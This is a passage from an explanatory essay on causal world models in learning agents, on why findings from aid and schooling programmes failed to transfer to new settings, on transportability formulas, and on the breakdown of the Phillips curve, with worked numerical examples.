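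DQN stores barometer readings but not whether the dog had just pressed the button. A dog that acts at random gets 40 percent of its high readings by pressing, so a walk without a coat, averaged over all high readings, seems to be worth 0.6 × 5.12 = 3.07. After a 5 percent discount for delay and the penalty of 1 for pressing, pressing seems to be worth 1.92, although pressing and then going out without a coat is really worth −1. The estimate of 1.92 is slightly higher than the 1.84 from putting on a coat and leaving after a low reading, so the error can start even from random behaviour.

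Ashton suggests that A2C avoids the mistake because a dog's current policy indicates whether it is likely to have pressed the button. It may matter as much that A2C's default settings count rewards over several steps, so a disappointing walk counts directly against the press that preceded it. Ashton also cautions that A2C's success might be peculiar to this set-up, and adds that letting the dog see its past actions might solve the problem. If so, information about past actions, which misled the imitators, would help the dog, as it helped the network that learned by driving.

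### When acting exposes a spurious link

An agent can expose a spurious link by acting, because a correlation that comes from a common cause disappears once the agent sets one of the variables. But the agent has to create situations that reveal this often enough and record what it did.

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives the example of someone who predicts sunrise from a rooster's crow. Moving out of earshot would show that the sun rises anyway, but a person who wanders at random may never get that far. Suppose a noisy measurement of the sun's position is wrong 1 percent of the time, while the crow fails as a predictor only when the person is out of earshot. If getting there takes ten correct random choices in a row, each with probability one half, it happens about 0.1 percent of the time. The crow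 then looks like the better predictor, and more random wandering won't change that.

Their remedy is to reward the agent for testing its graph. If one variable raises another in the graph, the agent earns a reward for making the first high while the second is low. The agent then adds the results to its data and learns the graph again. In a small simulated world with keys, chests and food, this produced better graphs than acting at random or pursuing the ordinary reward. But no amount of data can determine the graph if something hidden makes the same observation mean different things after different actions, as the button does for the dog.

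### What low regret requires

Some agents cope with many changes to their environment without being given a causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that such an agent must have learned one, at least implicitly. In their theorem, the agent is told how its environment has changed and chooses a policy without further practice. The changes include fixing any variable, shifting or flipping its values, hiding some of the agent's inputs, and choosing at random among such changes.

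If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its choices reveal the complete causal graph of everything that affects its utility (the payoff it is meant to maximise), along with all the probabilities. This includes variables the agent can't observe. If its regret is at most a small amount δ, its choices reveal an approximate graph. Weak links may be missing, and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

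The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a driver approaches a blind bend. Braking costs 1, and failing to brake for a pedestrian costs 10. An observer tells the driver that someone will clear the road of pedestrians with probability 1 − q and otherwise leave it alone. If p is the usual chance of a pedestrian, braking is worthwhile when 10 × q × p is greater than 1. A driver with no regret who starts braking at q = 0.5 therefore reveals that p = 0.2.

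The observer can then fix other variables and repeat the exercise. Suppose the driver starts braking at q = 0.25 when a nearby school is open, but only at q = 1 when it is closed. The chance of a pedestrian is then 0.4 with the school open and 0.1 with it closed, so the school affects pedestrians. If the switching point stays at 0.5 whether the dashboard light is set to on or off, the light has no effect. A driver who believed that an unlit dashboard meant a pedestrian chance of 0.05 would not brake even at q = 1. That driver would lose 2 on average instead of 1, a regret of 1.

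With a permitted regret of 0.1, a switch at q = 0.5 shows only that p is between 0.18 and 0.22, so a link that changes the chance of a pedestrian by less than 0.04 could go unnoticed.

The theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility by changing the environment, just as braking doesn't change whether a pedestrian is there. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves. The graph has to include all common causes, though the agent needn't observe them, and the observer has to know the utility function. The theorem also excludes finely balanced cases in which a variable affects the utility without ever changing its average.

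An agent whose graph is wrong about more than weak links must therefore have substantial regret under at least one of the changes. It may still do well in its present environment, and the theorem doesn't identify which change will cause the regret. The theorem also implies that if two graphs fit all the training data but require different decisions after some change, no learning method can guarantee low regret without further assumptions, however large the network is.

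### Extensions and objections

An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes with their own senses, whereas the theorem's agent is told about them. Richens and Everitt reply that being told makes the task easier, so an agent that has to detect the changes itself needs at least the same knowledge. The post's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains a separate model that it consults when deciding.

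The theorem also requires an agent to cope with a very wide range of changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the graph. Driving networks that do badly as soon as they leave the recorded driver's path are far from meeting the theorem's condition, so it gives no reason to think they have learned a correct graph.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, which covers most real robots. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that are not told which environment they are in, so anything they know about it must be in their memory of past events.

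Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace many environments with many goals in a single one. Their agent can observe everything relevant and pursues sequences of up to n goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices reveal it with an error of at most

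√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of about 0.11. The error shrinks as the sequences get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough plans. The formula gives no information when n = 1. A separate proof shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can choose perfectly even when none of these probabilities can be estimated from its choices to within a useful margin.

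## Aid and schooling programmes that did not transfer

The driving networks had learned a wrong graph from their recordings. An agent can also fail by learning the right graph for one place and acting on it somewhere else, which is a transfer failure. Two social programmes show this. One taught mothers about nutrition, first in southern India and then in Bangladesh. The other gave Kenyan schools extra teachers on short contracts, with a charity in charge at some schools and the government at others.

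### Teaching mothers about food

The Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a nutrition programme in 1980 with World Bank support. Its workers weighed young children every month, gave extra food to those growing too slowly, and advised their mothers. Malnutrition fell, and the programme got much of the credit. In the mid-1990s Bangladesh, where nearly 70 percent of young children were malnourished, started a similar project, also with the World Bank's help.

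The World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015*, an evaluation from 2005, sets out the reasoning behind the Bangladesh project. Its designers thought that bad feeding habits did at least as much as poverty to cause malnutrition. They recruited local mothers to run the weighing sessions and give advice, and they relied on this chain:

counselling → mother's knowledge → child's diet → child's growth

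The project also gave extra food to malnourished children and pregnant women. It aimed to cut severe malnutrition by 40 percent and moderate malnutrition by 25 percent in the areas it covered.

The project was not randomised, so the evaluators used a national survey to find similar children in other areas. In 1998, midway through, children in project areas were just over 0.1 standard deviations ahead on three measures of weight and height. By 2003 the differences were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. At best, the project had reduced malnutrition by 5 percent. The analysis later appeared as a journal article, *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition* (White and Masset, 2007). Other studies of the project reached different conclusions about whether it had any effect, but none found a large one.

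In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie attribute the failure to who buys and shares out food in the household. Teaching mothers helps children only if mothers control what the children eat. In Bangladesh, men usually do the shopping, and many wives live with a mother-in-law who has a say in how the family divides its food.

The World Bank evaluators reached a similar view. Only 17 percent of married women in households headed by a man decided on daily purchases, and only 10 percent of those living with their mother-in-law did. The evaluators call the neglect of husbands and mothers-in-law a missing link, meaning a step the project's plan overlooked. In a causal graph, control of the food is a missing variable, because it determines how much a mother's knowledge can change her child's diet.

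### Other reasons for the disappointing result

Household power is a plausible explanation for the two programmes' different results, but the evidence is incomplete. Two thirds of Bangladeshi women decided by themselves what to cook, so they had some control. The explanation also needs comparable figures for Tamil Nadu and an estimate of how much the programme's effect depended on who made that decision.

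Poverty and lack of time also kept women from using what they had learned. In project areas, 63 percent of women knew that a newborn should have the first milk, compared with 52 percent elsewhere. But for every practice the evaluators checked, fewer women followed the advice than knew it. Women told interviewers that they couldn't afford to eat more during pregnancy, and that heavy workloads and family opposition kept them from resting.

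The project also failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. Nearly 70 percent of eligible children got no extra food, and only 26 percent of those who enrolled received it for the recommended three months. More than a third of the mothers whose children received food said they had never had nutritional advice from the project. Both this programme and Tamil Nadu's fed children for slow growth even if they were well nourished. By Tamil Nadu's criteria, 37 percent of a group of well-off American children would have qualified. Because the two programmes shared this flaw, it probably can't explain the difference between the two countries.

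Events outside the project may explain why its effect faded. Rice harvests grew quickly in the late 1990s, incomes rose and the real price of rice fell, so children elsewhere caught up. A separate report from the World Bank's Dhaka office, *The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), confirms that malnutrition was falling nationally, though about 40 percent of young children were still too short for their age in 2004.

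The extra food helped the children who received it. The evaluators' best estimate is that it added about 0.6 standard deviations to the weight of babies under one and more than 0.4 to that of older children. The last link in the causal chain, from diet to growth, therefore seems to have held in Bangladesh. The weak links were earlier, between the project's advice and what the children ate.

Based on the 2003 results, the evaluators calculated that the project spent $4,095 per life saved. In their simulation, giving rice to families with children would have cost $2,223 per life saved. On the 1998 results, the two options cost almost the same per life saved, so the size of the mistake in choosing the project depends on which results one uses.

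### The same contract from two employers

The Kenyan case is a cleaner comparison because researchers randomised who ran the programme. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts and paid them much less than civil servants. These teachers could lose their jobs if they performed badly, which gave them a reason to work hard. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a national scheme, with a trial to guide its design.

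Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, report on 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces. They assigned 64 schools to receive a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 to receive one through the government, and 64 to receive none. The contracts were identical. The programme ran from June 2010 to October 2011, when pupils took tests in English and maths. The table gives the effects in standard deviations of the test scores, with standard errors in brackets:

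| | Charity | Government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.11) | 0.03 (0.12) |
| Adjusted for earlier scores | 0.18 (0.09) | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.10) |
| Change within each school | 0.18 (0.09) | −0.02 (0.10) | 0.20 (0.09) |

The usual summary is that the programme worked under the charity and failed under the government, but this depends on adjusting for pupils' scores before the programme. Pupils in the government group started 0.14 ahead of the control group, and those in the charity group only 0.04 ahead. The government group finished 0.12 ahead, so it had gained nothing relative to the control group. Bold and colleagues found no sign of tampering with the randomisation and little sign of faulty tests, and concluded that the initial gap was due to chance. If so, adjusting for it is the right choice. Even then, the 95 percent confidence interval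 for the adjusted difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.35.

The government paid its teachers an average of three months late, while the charity paid its teachers an average of two months late. Monitors visited 96 percent of the charity's teachers and 85 percent of the government's. The government's teachers were more often friends or relatives of existing staff or school committee members, but these connections were not associated with smaller gains.

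Bold and colleagues attribute about half of the gap to politics. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the government may have expected similar treatment. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about a short contract ending. Thirty-eight percent of the government's teachers said the union represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of the charity's.

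In the government group, test gains were 0.29 lower where the teacher had contact with the union and 0.26 lower where one of the 18,000 worked at the same school. The charity group showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that the gains were lower because the schools were worse. But nobody randomised contact with the union, and both results are only weakly significant.

*Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that strong effects are lost in weak public institutions. The published version reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about governments. The trial also varied teachers' pay, who hired them and whether the school committee received training. The government's best combination was high pay, central hiring and a trained committee, which raised scores by 0.53. But only four schools used it, and a simpler analysis in earlier versions had found that none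 of these variations mattered. The national scheme left out the training. The trial version most like the national scheme had an estimated effect of −0.25, which also came from four schools and was not statistically significant.

### Marking what differs

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, offer a formal way to decide whether a result from one place applies in another. They start with a causal graph that both places share. Wherever the mechanism behind a variable might differ between the two, they add an extra node, usually called S, with an arrow into that variable. The result is a selection diagram. For the nutrition programme, a simple version would be:

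S → who controls food → child's diet

counselling → mother's knowledge → child's diet → child's growth

The S means that the two places may differ in who controls food. Leaving out an arrow from S to the child's growth means assuming that children of the same kind respond to the same diet in the same way in both places. As in ordinary causal graphs, leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. A cautious analyst could draw an arrow from S to every variable, but then the trial at the first location would be no help at the second.

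Let X be the counselling, Y the child's growth and Z who controls the food. An asterisk marks probabilities in the second place. The transport formula is

P*(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | do(X = x), Z = z) × P*(Z = z)

The first factor in the formula comes from the trial, and the second comes from a survey in the new place. By the rules of probability, the effect in the new place is a weighted average of the effects there for each kind of household. The weights are the shares of each kind of household there, because counselling does not change who controls the food. The analyst can use the first place's effect for each kind, because in the diagram S affects growth only through Z.

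Suppose counselling raises growth by 0.20 standard deviations in households where mothers control the food and has no effect in others. In a region where mothers control the food in 90 percent of households, the average effect is 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. In a second region, where they do so in 30 percent, it is 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06, a third of what a planner relying on the first region's result would expect. If a rice ration at the same cost added 0.12 in both regions, counselling would be the better choice in the first region and the ration in the second. Choosing counselling in the second region would mean a regret of 0.06, the difference between the two effects there.

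The answer also depends on how one measures control. Applying the same invented effect to the Bangladeshi figures gives 0.13 if control means deciding what to cook, and 0.03 if it means deciding what to buy.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that a proxy for the right variable can also mislead. In their example, a treatment's effect depends on age, but a trial in Los Angeles recorded only language skill, which rises with age. If language skill differs in New York because people there are older or younger, the Los Angeles result needs reweighting. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn language sooner, the result applies unchanged. Without data on age, researchers can't tell which is true.

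When the programme changes Z, the weights must be the shares of each value of Z after the programme has started, P*(Z = z | do(X = x)). Suppose a Kenyan contract teacher raises scores by 0.30 if she believes she could lose her job and by nothing if she doesn't. If 60 percent of teachers believe it under the charity and 7 percent under the government, the average effects are 0.18 and 0.02. The government could then learn a lot before test results arrive by hiring a few teachers and asking what they believe. But this works only if nothing unrecorded, such as a good head teacher, affects both the teachers' beliefs and their pupils' scores.

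### When no reweighting works

Sometimes the available data can't give the answer. Suppose that S also has a direct arrow into growth, because unrecorded infections may change how children in the second place respond to food. Records there show that children whose mothers choose to attend counselling are 0.20 standard deviations heavier than others. The counselling may have caused the difference, or it may have done nothing and richer mothers may have been more likely both to attend and to have heavy children. Both explanations fit these records and the trial from the first place, since the diagram allows growth to work differently in the two places, so no formula that uses only these data can be right in both cases.

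Pearl and Bareinboim use such pairs of accounts to prove that a result does not transfer. To show that a result does transfer, they use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). If the rules can separate every do() from S, each part of the expression comes either from experiments at the first site or from ordinary records at the second, and the effect transfers. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports a proof that if the rules can't do this for the effect of one variable on another, that effect can't be worked out. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether an effect transfers, given any selection diagram.

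Even where the formula is valid, data from the first place may not provide the numbers it requires. If mothers controlled the food in every household in the trial, the trial would not show what counselling does in other households. If only a few households were of the other kind, the effect in them would be hard to estimate. In the example where mothers control the food in 90 percent of households, a trial that assigns half of the children to counselling needs about 970 children to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect of 0.18. It needs about 8,700 to have the same chance of detecting that the effect differs between the two kinds of household.

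### Is this only a missing variable?

One could argue that a transfer failure is just a missing-variable error. Selection diagrams seem to support this, because S is a node like any other and moving to a new place amounts to changing its value. This also fits Bagiński and Shovelain's view that a graph which seems to break was missing something. If "place" or "time" belongs in the graph, the graph that failed was incomplete from the start.

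Adding "place" to the model is correct in principle, but the agent still doesn't know what to do. Place never varies in records from Tamil Nadu, so it can't correlate with anything in them, and more local data won't show whether it matters. The agent has to replace "place" with a variable it can measure in both places, such as who controls the food, and it has to know which variable to choose before it acts.

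In the worked example, 0.18 is the correct average for the first place even though control of the food is left out. The omission matters only once the shares change. In the job-training example, by contrast, leaving out motivation biased the ministry's estimate even for the people it had studied.

Further research at the original site would help only if the missing variable varies enough there. With 10 percent of households in the second group, a large enough trial could detect the difference. The earlier Kenyan trial of contract teachers could not show whether the employer mattered, because a charity had run the programme, so Bold and colleagues had to randomise the employer.

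Even then, "employer" may be too broad a variable. Some of the government's versions may have worked. The union's opposition was partly a reaction to the size of the national scheme, so part of the failure may have come from the government's own action rather than from an existing difference. A full graph would need a path from national hiring through union opposition to teachers' expectations.

### Cartwright's doubts and Pearl's reply

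Cartwright doubts that formal methods remove the main difficulty. In *The Limitations of Randomised Controlled Trials*, Cartwright and Deaton compare moving from a trial to a policy with building a bridge. However rigorous the trial, the whole argument is weak if it relies on a vague claim that the new setting is similar. They agree with Pearl that researchers can't apply results to a new setting without some account of why the programme works, but they object to what that account requires. A randomised trial is convincing because it needs few assumptions about causes. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2017) argue that this advantage disappears when researchers apply the result elsewhere, because they then need a complete and correct account of the causal structure.

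Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replies that the new assumptions are easier to defend than the ones a trial avoids. A trial removes the need to know why people choose a treatment. Transporting its result requires knowing how two populations differ, which researchers may understand much better than why people choose a treatment. He adds that the assumptions are unavoidable, so their strength is no reason to prefer another method. If the test shows that an effect does not transfer under a given diagram, no other method will succeed without further assumptions.

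Pearl is right that "complete and correct" is too strong a requirement. The transport formula needs only enough variables to block the paths from S to the outcome. Differences in who would choose the treatment don't matter, because the trial has removed their influence. But his example of a manageable assumption is about recruiting patients for a trial, which researchers partly control. They have no control over how households in Tamil Nadu differ from those in Bangladesh.

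His second argument starts from an existing diagram. It can show that no weaker set of assumptions would be enough, but not that the assumptions are true. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms two places share is harder than drawing a graph for either one. They also leave aside some cases in which the graphs differ, for example because an arrow points the other way in the second place. The method is most useful for working out what to measure before copying a programme. A planner who has never thought about mothers-in-law will leave them out of the diagram, and the formula will give the wrong forecast without any warning.

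A trial in the new setting can catch such an omission if the agent waits for the result. Kenya hired the 18,000 teachers while such a trial was still under way. At about $135 a month each, their pay came to roughly $29 million a year. Bold and colleagues had no data on what these teachers' pupils learned.

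## Inflation and unemployment: a relation that changed when it was used

Kenya's national hiring scheme may have changed the expectations that gave contract teachers a reason to work hard. Economists had argued since the 1960s about a larger case of the same kind, in which a government's policy of accepting higher inflation to get lower unemployment changes what people expect.

The argument concerns the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found, in British records going back to 1861, that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, looked for the same pattern in the United States. They found a looser one, which seemed to have shifted upwards since the 1940s, and turned it into a rough curve for prices. Stable prices would require about 5.5 percent unemployment, while 3 percent unemployment would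 bring inflation of about 4.5 percent a year. They called the curve a "menu of choice". A government that takes the menu literally has this graph:

policy → unemployment → inflation

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued in the late 1960s that the relation between inflation and unemployment was missing a variable, expected inflation. In *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968), Friedman notes that people bargain over money wages but care about what those wages will buy. A few years earlier, Brazilians had expected prices to rise by more than 75 percent a year, so wages had to rise that fast to keep up. When Brazil then cut inflation to about 45 percent, wages kept rising on the old expectations and unemployment rose sharply.

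Friedman also explains why inflation lowers unemployment for a while. If a central bank speeds up money growth, spending rises, and prices respond sooner than wages. Labour becomes cheaper for employers, but workers still judge their pay by the old prices and think it has improved, so employment grows. Once workers notice the higher prices, they ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to what Friedman called the natural rate. The bank can keep unemployment below that rate only by raising inflation again and again. Friedman guessed that the first effects last two to five years and that full adjustment takes a couple of decades.

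### Ten years at 3 percent

A simple model shows what the missing variable does:

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment)

The natural rate of unemployment is 5 percent, and people expect inflation to be the same as last year. Inflation starts at 2 percent, and the government then holds unemployment at 3 percent. An agent whose causal graph lacks expectations treats the starting 2 percent as a constant and forecasts inflation of 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 percent for every year.

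| Year | Expected by the public | Actual inflation | Agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 12% | 3% |

The first year's result fits the wrong graph. After that the agent could notice the error. But if it only moved its curve up each year to fit the latest figure, its predictions would never miss by more than one point, and it might blame the misses on a run of bad luck.

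Adding up the equation over several years gives

final inflation − initial inflation = 0.5 × (sum of 5 − unemployment over the years)

If inflation ends where it began, unemployment must therefore have averaged 5 percent. After ten years at 3 percent unemployment, returning to 2 percent inflation takes ten years at 7 percent, or the same total excess over 5 percent spread over a different number of years.

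### The American record

The next table compares the model with official annual figures for US unemployment and consumer prices. Each forecast uses the previous year's actual inflation and the current year's unemployment. The 5 and the 0.5 are still illustrative numbers, not estimates.

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 1967 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
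| 1968 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 1973 | 4.9% | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| 1974 | 5.6% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 1979 | 5.8% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% | 10.3% |

Between 1966 and 1969 unemployment hardly moved while inflation nearly doubled, much as Friedman's account implies. In 1974 unemployment was close to the rate that the old menu had paired with stable prices, but inflation was 11 percent. Cochrane's *Friedman 1968 at 50* (2018) describes inflation alone from Friedman's speech until 1970, then inflation and unemployment together. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) says that Friedman and Phelps were essentially alone in predicting that the correlation of the 1960s would break down.

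But the model is also off on inflation by three to five percentage points in 1973, 1974, 1979 and 1980. Oil prices jumped in those years, and the model has no variable for them.

### Lucas and Goodhart

Robert Lucas showed in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) why adding past inflation to the equation may not resolve Friedman's objection. Economists had used most of the major forecasting models to test whether lasting inflation leaves average unemployment unchanged, and found in every case that it does not. Lucas argued that such tests were irrelevant to that question.

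An example with the numbers above shows why. Suppose that only surprises matter, so that

unemployment = 5 − 2 × (inflation − expected inflation)

This is the earlier equation rearranged. Suppose also that inflation varies randomly around 2 percent and people sensibly expect 2 percent. An analyst will then find that unemployment = 9 − 2 × inflation. The fit is perfect, and adding last year's inflation doesn't improve it. To get 3 percent unemployment, the analyst recommends 3 percent inflation. Once the government raises average inflation to 3 percent, people expect it, unemployment returns to 5 percent, and the fitted line becomes 11 − 2 × inflation.

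Now suppose instead that inflation has some persistence, so that half of any departure from 2 percent carries over to the next year. Sensible people expect 1 + 0.5 × last year's inflation, and the analyst finds

unemployment = 7 − 2 × inflation + last year's inflation

This equation does include past inflation. If inflation is the same every year, the equation predicts that unemployment will be 7 minus inflation, so a steady 4 percent inflation would keep unemployment at 3 percent. But people who live with steady 4 percent inflation learn to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5 percent. The coefficient on last year's inflation described how people forecast under the old policy, and they have reason to forecast differently under a new one.

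This argument, now called the Lucas critique, applies to any decision that depends on the future. Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary investment tax credit could stimulate about seven times as much investment as a permanent one, because firms would hurry to use it. An analyst who measured the effect of one kind of credit would badly misjudge the other. Models can still forecast well over a few months if their users keep refitting them. Lucas noted that the fitted Phillips curves roughly predicted the start of the inflation but not the adverse shift that followed. He recommended that governments adopt stable, well-understood rules, because people's responses are hard to predict unless they know the policy.

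Goodhart's law began in 1975 as a remark about a different relation, that of the demand for money to incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England had estimated this relation and hoped to control the money supply by setting the interest rate. After a reform in 1971 let banks compete more freely, the money supply grew much faster than the equations predicted. Goodhart's remark that regularities collapse when used for control was partly a joke, and unlike Lucas, he proposed no general mechanism. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later and usually refers to people gaming a score.

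### Can an intervention break a graph?

Bagiński and Shovelain hold that a graph can seem to break under an intervention only if it left something out. Their argument works well for the simple model. The fuller graph is

last year's inflation → expected inflation → inflation ← unemployment

Holding unemployment at 3 percent doesn't change any arrow in this graph or the coefficient of 0.5, so the graph correctly predicts inflation of 3, 4 and 5 percent. Only the raw relation between unemployment and inflation has changed, because past policy now affects present inflation through expectations.

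Lucas's point makes the test harder. People who have watched inflation climb every year may start to expect last year's rate plus the latest increase, instead of just last year's rate. Inflation then goes 3, 5, 8, 12 percent, and the fuller graph appears to fail too. The repair is to add the government's policy rule as a variable that affects how people form expectations. Lucas does much the same when he writes a model's behavioural coefficients as functions of the policy. So his critique fits Bagiński and Shovelain's argument if the graph can include policy rules as well as yearly policy settings.

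However, no failure could count against the argument, because whenever a relation collapses, one can say afterwards that a variable was missing. The argument is a sensible convention about what a complete graph contains, but it gives a government little warning that a relation will collapse. In a country where people have always expected inflation of about 2 percent, expectations are as invisible in the records as "place" was in those from Tamil Nadu. Leaving them out does little harm until the government's policy changes them.

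Friedman argued that a Phillips curve should be stable wherever average inflation has been stable, and should lie higher in countries and periods with more inflation. American records alone showed little of this pattern, but an analyst in 1960 could have looked for it by comparing countries.

Part of the problem was that "lower unemployment" is an ambiguous intervention, like "raise HDL". A central bank can lower unemployment indirectly, using surprise inflation to push it below the natural rate for a time. A government can also lower the natural rate, for example by improving information about vacancies. If unemployment falls from 5 percent to 3 because the natural rate has fallen to 3, the model predicts no extra inflation.

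### When the public has the wrong graph

Lucas assumed that people eventually understand the policy they live under. Spiegler, in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, asks what happens if they fit a wrong graph to accurate data instead. In his model, a central bank chooses a policy, the public sees the choice and forecasts inflation, and output rises above normal only if inflation exceeds the forecast:

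output = inflation − forecast + a little noise

The public's graph is

policy → inflation ← output

It reverses the link between inflation and output, and it leaves out the public's own forecasts.

Spiegler's 2016 version of the paper has a simple case in which inflation is either low (0) or high (1). Tight policy always gives low inflation. Suppose that loose policy gives high inflation 80 percent of the time, and that the bank flips a coin between the two policies. Over 1,000 periods the records settle down like this:

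| Policy | Inflation | Output | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Loose | 1 | 0.6 | 400 |
| Loose | 0 | −0.4 | 100 |

When policy is loose, the correct inflation forecast is 400 / 500 = 0.8. But the public treats output as a cause of inflation that is independent of policy, so it weights each level of output by how often it occurs in all 1,000 periods. High inflation goes with output of 0.6, which occurs in 400 of them, so the forecast is only 0.4. (Output near 0 adds almost nothing to the forecast, because the few loose-policy periods in which noise produces it nearly always have low inflation, −0.4 being closer to 0 than 0.6 is.) Average output therefore stays (400 × 0.6 − 100 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.2 above normal.

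The bank gains only if its policy is erratic. If it chooses loose policy with frequency q, the average gain is 0.8 × q × (1 − q), which is greatest when q is one half and zero when policy is always loose. To keep the gain, the bank must sometimes choose tight policy, even though loose policy gives more output on any single occasion.

Spiegler proves that the public's forecasts are right on average for any data if and only if its graph has no v-collider. A public that believed in policy → output → inflation would also be wrong about the economy, but the bank could not exploit it. If all the variables are normally distributed, the bank cannot exploit any wrong graph in this way, because the errors cancel out. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the classic results against exploiting the Phillips curve don't require the public to understand the economy perfectly.

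The public in this example could discover its mistake by counting how often high inflation follows loose policy. The same objection applied to the dieter, but it is stronger here because banks and large firms employ people to do such counting. Spiegler has studied related models in which a public with a reversed Phillips curve can settle into a personal equilibrium where its forecasts respond too weakly to news. In *A Simple Model of Monetary Policy under Phillips-Curve Causal Disagreements*, Spiegler (2021) finds that the central bank's best policy can then be muted as well.

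Ordinary people and economists hold different causal beliefs about inflation. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a study by Binetti and co-authors in which 60 percent of Americans thought that high interest rates cause high inflation and supported cutting rates to fight it. Households in another study explained that firms pass on their borrowing costs, whereas experts expected higher rates to reduce demand.

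### Did anyone believe in the menu?

Later writers may have partly invented the government that relied on the naive graph. Samuelson and Solow wrote that their menu of choices between inflation and unemployment applied only to the next few years, and that policy might shift it, possibly by changing expectations. They left open whether steady inflation would accelerate.

Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, checked how other economists cited Samuelson and Solow's paper. Up to about 1968, he found nobody who took it to show that inflation was worth having. Many cited it as bad news, because it suggested that full employment and stable prices were incompatible. Others, including the standard survey of inflation theory from 1963, cited it for the finding that the American curve had shifted. Clear claims that Samuelson and Solow had persuaded economists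 that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment was stable appeared only around 1977, after Friedman had begun to tell the history that way. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* argues that Friedman wanted his speech to make a case for fixed policy rules, not to attack policies based on the Phillips curve.

Forder's evidence is convincing about this paper, but less so about policy in general. Lucas wrote in the 1970s that the main forecasting models had implied a lasting trade-off ever since they first included wages and prices, and that people took the resulting case for sustained inflation seriously. So a model can contain the naive graph even if no economist would defend it in print. Forder also reports that Solow later accepted a colleague's criticism that the 1960 paper had been too optimistic in tone. Magness, in *Historical Revision and the alleged "myth"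 of an exploitable Phillips Curve*, suspects the revisionists of protecting Samuelson's reputation. According to Bruegel's *Milton Friedman's "The role of monetary policy"*, the economist Edward Nelson calls it a fallacy that the 1960 paper already contained Friedman and Phelps's version of the curve.

### Slack and oil

A government with the right graph but the wrong estimate of the natural rate could still have produced the inflation of the 1970s. Friedman warned that nobody had a reliable way to measure that rate. If it is 6 percent and the government thinks it is 5, holding unemployment at 5 raises inflation by half a percentage point every year. The economist Athanasios Orphanides has argued that American officials made this kind of mistake in the 1970s because the figures they had overstated the economy's unused capacity. Accelerating inflation alone therefore can't show whether policymakers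 left out expectations or misjudged the natural rate.

Other economists put most of the blame on oil and food prices. These can explain the model's large errors in 1973–74 and 1979–80, but not the rise in inflation before 1970. How long such a shock lasts still depends on expectations. If oil adds four points to inflation for one year and people expect last year's rate, inflation stays four points higher until unemployment has exceeded its natural rate by a total of eight percentage-point-years (for example, two points for four years). If people ignore the shock, inflation drops back the next year. The United States after 1974 was between these two cases. Inflation fell by 5.2 points in two years, and in the model high unemployment accounts for only 3.1 points of that.

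### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The pandemic gave expectation-based models another test. The table applies the same equation to the United States with two assumptions about what people expected:

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation | Forecast if people expect last year's rate | Forecast if people expect 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3.6% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
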